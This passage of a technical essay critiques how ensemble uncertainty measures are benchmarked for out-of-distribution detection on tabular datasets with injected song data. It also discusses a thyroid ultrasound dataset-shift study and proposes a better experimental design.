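The networks' results vary surprisingly widely between rounds, even with plenty of data. On Abalone, which has more than 400 familiar test rows per round, ent averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.4, which would occur if eight rounds scored 1 and two scored 0. Most rounds must therefore score close to 1 or close to 0. This would happen if the songs all lay far from the familiar data in roughly the same direction. The ten members would then either disagree about almost all of them or agree about almost all of them, so 400 songs would give little more information than one.

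If the ten rounds were independent, a standard deviation of 0.35 would give the average a standard error of 0.11. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because any two rounds share eight of their nine parts of training data.

We cannot judge the difference between two measures from these deviations. On Abalone, the six measures' mean AUROCs are within 0.005 of each other, although each measure has a standard deviation of about 0.35 between rounds, so they almost certainly rise and fall together. If two AUROCs each have a standard deviation of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.999, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.016. A proper test would use the difference between the measures in each round, but the published tables give only each measure's own deviation.

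Average ranks ignore the size of the gaps between measures, so they are especially hard to interpret for the MLPs, where the six measures are within 0.01 of each other on seven datasets.

The 23 datasets are also not fully independent, because Red Wine and White Wine have the same kind of features and every dataset uses the same source of OOD rows. Even a very small p-value on this benchmark would support a claim about how the measures rank songs, but could not show that the ranking holds for other shifts.

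### What the song test contains

Year MSD describes each song by 90 audio measurements, while most of these datasets have far fewer features. The published description of the test does not specify which measurements replace which features. It also describes rescaling the songs with the means and variances of the ID training data, which could mean two different things.

One possibility is to treat a song like any other new row, subtracting the training mean from each value and dividing by the training standard deviation. The other is to rescale the songs so that each column has the same mean and spread as the training data. Most individual song values would then look ordinary, and only their combinations would be unusual.

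The results suggest the first reading is correct. On Abalone, Red Wine and White Wine, the MLPs' AU has an AUROC of 0.000 in every round. If the columns had matched, many songs would have had ordinary values, and the MLPs should have been less confident about at least some songs than about some familiar inputs.

Under the first reading, the test's difficulty depends on the dataset's units. The table shows where two songs with values of 40 and 60 on some audio measurement end up, in standard deviations from the training mean.

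| Column in the familiar data | Mean | Standard deviation | Song value 40 | Song value 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A length recorded as a fraction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 395 | 595 |
| An age in years | 45 | 15 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| A computer's memory in kilobytes | 12,000 | 12,000 | −0.997 | −0.995 |

Both songs are very extreme in the first column and ordinary in the second. In the third, they are ordinary and nearly identical, because both look like a computer with almost no memory.

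This may be why detection is so poor on Machine CPU, which has memory columns of this kind and classes based on computer performance. A machine with almost no memory will perform poorly, and the ensemble members should agree on that, so low AU and low EU would be sensible for the row as the model receives it. The published results cannot confirm this explanation, because it depends on which song measurements went into which columns. The shell measurements in Abalone, by contrast, are usually stored as fractions, which is consistent with the networks' total confidence there.

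Extreme values make networks more confident, while a tree's output stops changing once values are past its last threshold. If, in each column, all the songs are past the last threshold on the same side, each tree sends them all to the same leaf. The songs then all have the same score, and the AUROC is the share of familiar inputs that score lower than the songs, with ties counting half.

Such ties can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose all the songs have the same score, which is higher than the scores of 60 out of 100 familiar inputs, equal to 30 and lower than 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. But a threshold just below the shared score flags every song along with 40 familiar inputs, and one just above it flags no songs. Ties among familiar inputs are also likely on datasets such as ERA and LEV, which have only four features and so probably many repeated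 rows.

Categorical columns raise a different problem, because their random values are all familiar categories, drawn with equal probability and independently of the other columns. Rare categories therefore appear too often, and some rows are impossible, such as a borrower who is a tenant in one column and owns the same home outright in another. A network receives categories as zeros and ones, so these columns never take extreme values. If all of a dataset's features were categorical, the test would contain no song data, only random combinations of the dataset's own categories.

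The numerical columns can also produce impossible rows, with fractional or negative values where the real data contain only whole-number ratings. A user could catch many of these rows by checking whether each value is allowed and lies within the range of the training data. This check would easily catch a row 395 standard deviations from the mean, so an ensemble that detects the same row does no better than the check. The benchmark would be more informative if it compared the six measures with such a check.

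Malinin and colleagues tested no dataset with both songs and CT scans, so their high AUROCs on the KDD datasets could be due to the scans, the datasets or the models.

### A natural shift in ultrasound images

Real shifts are often subtler, as when a hospital buys a new scanner but still examines the same organ for the same disease. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained an ensemble of five image networks on one public dataset, TN5000, to tell benign from malignant thyroid nodules, then applied it unchanged to another, TN3K.

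| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 |
| Share malignant | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| Average gap between confidence and observed frequency | 0.014 | 0.190 |

The AUROCs in this table measure how well the ensemble separates malignant from benign nodules, not how well it detects unfamiliar images. Both the predictions and their calibration became much worse on TN3K.

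Sadib and colleagues compared mutual information with predictive variance and with a score based on the highest average probability on held-out TN5000 images. They removed the most uncertain images step by step and averaged the error rate on the rest, so lower is better. The highest-probability score did best at 0.031, followed by variance at 0.036 and mutual information at 0.045.

With two classes, the score based on the highest probability ranks images exactly as TU does under any of the six measures, because all of them rise as the average probability approaches one half. The lead of this score therefore agrees with the earlier finding that TU finds mistakes better than EU. Mutual information also did worse than variance, possibly because it gives extra weight to disagreement near 0 and 1, while mistakes are most common near one half.

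Sadib and colleagues used only mutual information on TN3K, so their results can't establish whether the order of the three scores changes under shift. Mutual information did rise on the unfamiliar TN3K images. The threshold was set so that about half of the TN5000 development images would pass, but only 126 of the 614 TN3K images passed and the other 79.5% were flagged.

These two percentages give one point on the ROC curve for telling the datasets apart. If the scores, after some rescaling, were normally distributed with the same spread in both datasets, the detection AUROC would be about 0.72. This is a rough estimate from a single threshold, but it suggests that mutual information responded to the change without separating the datasets cleanly.

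Part of the rise may come from how the nodules were cropped rather than from the patients or scanners. The crops were based on rectangular boxes in TN5000 and on traced outlines in TN3K, and Sadib and colleagues could not isolate the effect of this difference. Even so, a natural shift of this kind models what happens after deployment better than rows of song data do.

Even when disagreement was low, the system's biopsy recommendations were correct less often than intended. It recommended a biopsy for 94 of the 126 images that passed the threshold, and 22 of those nodules were benign, so 76.6% of the recommendations were correct, against a target of 95%. With a looser threshold, meant to let 80% of images pass, the share fell to 62.4%.

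### Whether uncertainty is the wrong question

Every TN3K image that passed the threshold counts as a failure of OOD detection, because it came from the new dataset. But if the ensemble classifies an image correctly, a hospital may have no reason to withhold the prediction. Critics of uncertainty-based detection object that an ensemble's uncertainty is about the label, while OOD detection is about where the input came from. The result from Paplhám and colleagues supports this objection, because the best possible detector, the likelihood ratio, does not involve labels.

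Suppose that no tree in any member of an ensemble tests a particular column of the data, because the column does not help to predict the class. Any change to that column's values would then leave every prediction the same. The six measures are calculated from the predictions, so none of them could detect the change, however many members the ensemble had.

An alternative is to measure how unusual the input itself is. Gillis and Trappenberg regard ensembles of deep networks as the gold standard for uncertainty, but they also place several single-network methods based on distance or density in the top tier for OOD detection. One such method measures the distance from the network's internal representation of an input to the centre of each class. These methods need only one pass through one network. They depend on what the network learned to represent, so they may also ignore a column that is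 irrelevant to the labels.

One defence of ensembles is that the best possible detector can't be built, because it requires the distribution of the OOD inputs, which nobody knows in advance. A detector could instead use only the ID density and flag the inputs where it is lowest, but which inputs it flags would depend on the units used to measure them.

Suppose a bank's loans have a density of 0.00003 per euro near 20,000 euros and 0.000005 per euro near 200,000 euros, so the larger loans count as rarer. If the bank records the natural logarithm of the amount instead, each density is multiplied by the amount, which gives 0.6 for the smaller loans and 1.0 for the larger ones. The smaller loans then count as rarer, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. Decision trees are less affected, because taking logarithms keeps the amounts in the same order and so allows the same splits.

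A second defence is that a detector meant to catch inputs the model cannot handle may not need to flag unfamiliar inputs that it handles correctly. Haas and Hüllermeier want a model to detect when it is not competent and trigger a fallback, such as passing a malicious loan application or an unknown medical condition to a human. The ultrasound results give this defence some support, since mutual information rose on a dataset where accuracy fell by 22 percentage points.

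The second defence is reasonable, but it changes how the measures should be evaluated. If the aim is to avoid unreliable predictions, the evaluation should count mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which requires real labels for both. The tabular benchmark can't provide this count because its songs have no correct wine-quality label. AUROC is a suitable score for detecting a change in the data, but the six measures should then have to outperform detectors that use the inputs directly.

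### A test that would separate the causes

A better experiment would separate the factors that the present one confounds. It would apply every kind of shift to every dataset, with both trees and networks, and compute all six measures from the same predictions. Five kinds of shift would cover most of the explanations discussed so far.

| Shift | How to produce it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | Move one numerical column by 1, 2, 4, 8 or more standard deviations | The effect of distance |
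| Strange combinations | Shuffle each column separately among the familiar test rows | Unusual rows made only of ordinary values |
| Missing class | Train without one class and use its rows as OOD inputs | A kind of case absent from training |
| New source | Use rows from another hospital, bank or year | Natural shift |
| Songs | Repeat the existing test and publish the choice of columns | A link to the earlier results |

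Researchers can test most of these shifts by running the altered rows through ensembles they already have. Only the missing-class shift requires training new ones. The extra training is worthwhile because this shift is closest to the usual motivating example of a patient whose disease was absent from the training data.

The missing class would also be a hard test for the ordinal measures. If an ensemble is trained without the "good" credit rating, its members may divide their predictions for "good" cases between the neighbouring ratings, "fair" and "very good". Ord-ent gives less weight to disagreement between nearby ratings than between distant ones, so it could lose the advantage it has on the songs. If the missing class is "excellent", all the members may confidently predict "very good", and none of the six measures would flag the input.

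Training several ensembles on the same rows with different seeds would show how much of the noise comes from the ensemble members, and testing one ensemble on several samples of OOD rows would show how much comes from the sample. If the explanation above is right, the all-or-nothing results on Abalone should depend much more on the members than on the sample.

The analysis should then use differences between measures in each round, such as bin-ent minus bin-var for the effect of entropy and ord-ent minus bin-ent for the effect of class order. Entropy's lead with trees can be attributed to the measure if it holds across all five shifts, and to the test if it appears only with songs and extreme values. The stepwise shift would also show at what distance the trees' scores stop changing and whether the networks' AU keeps falling.
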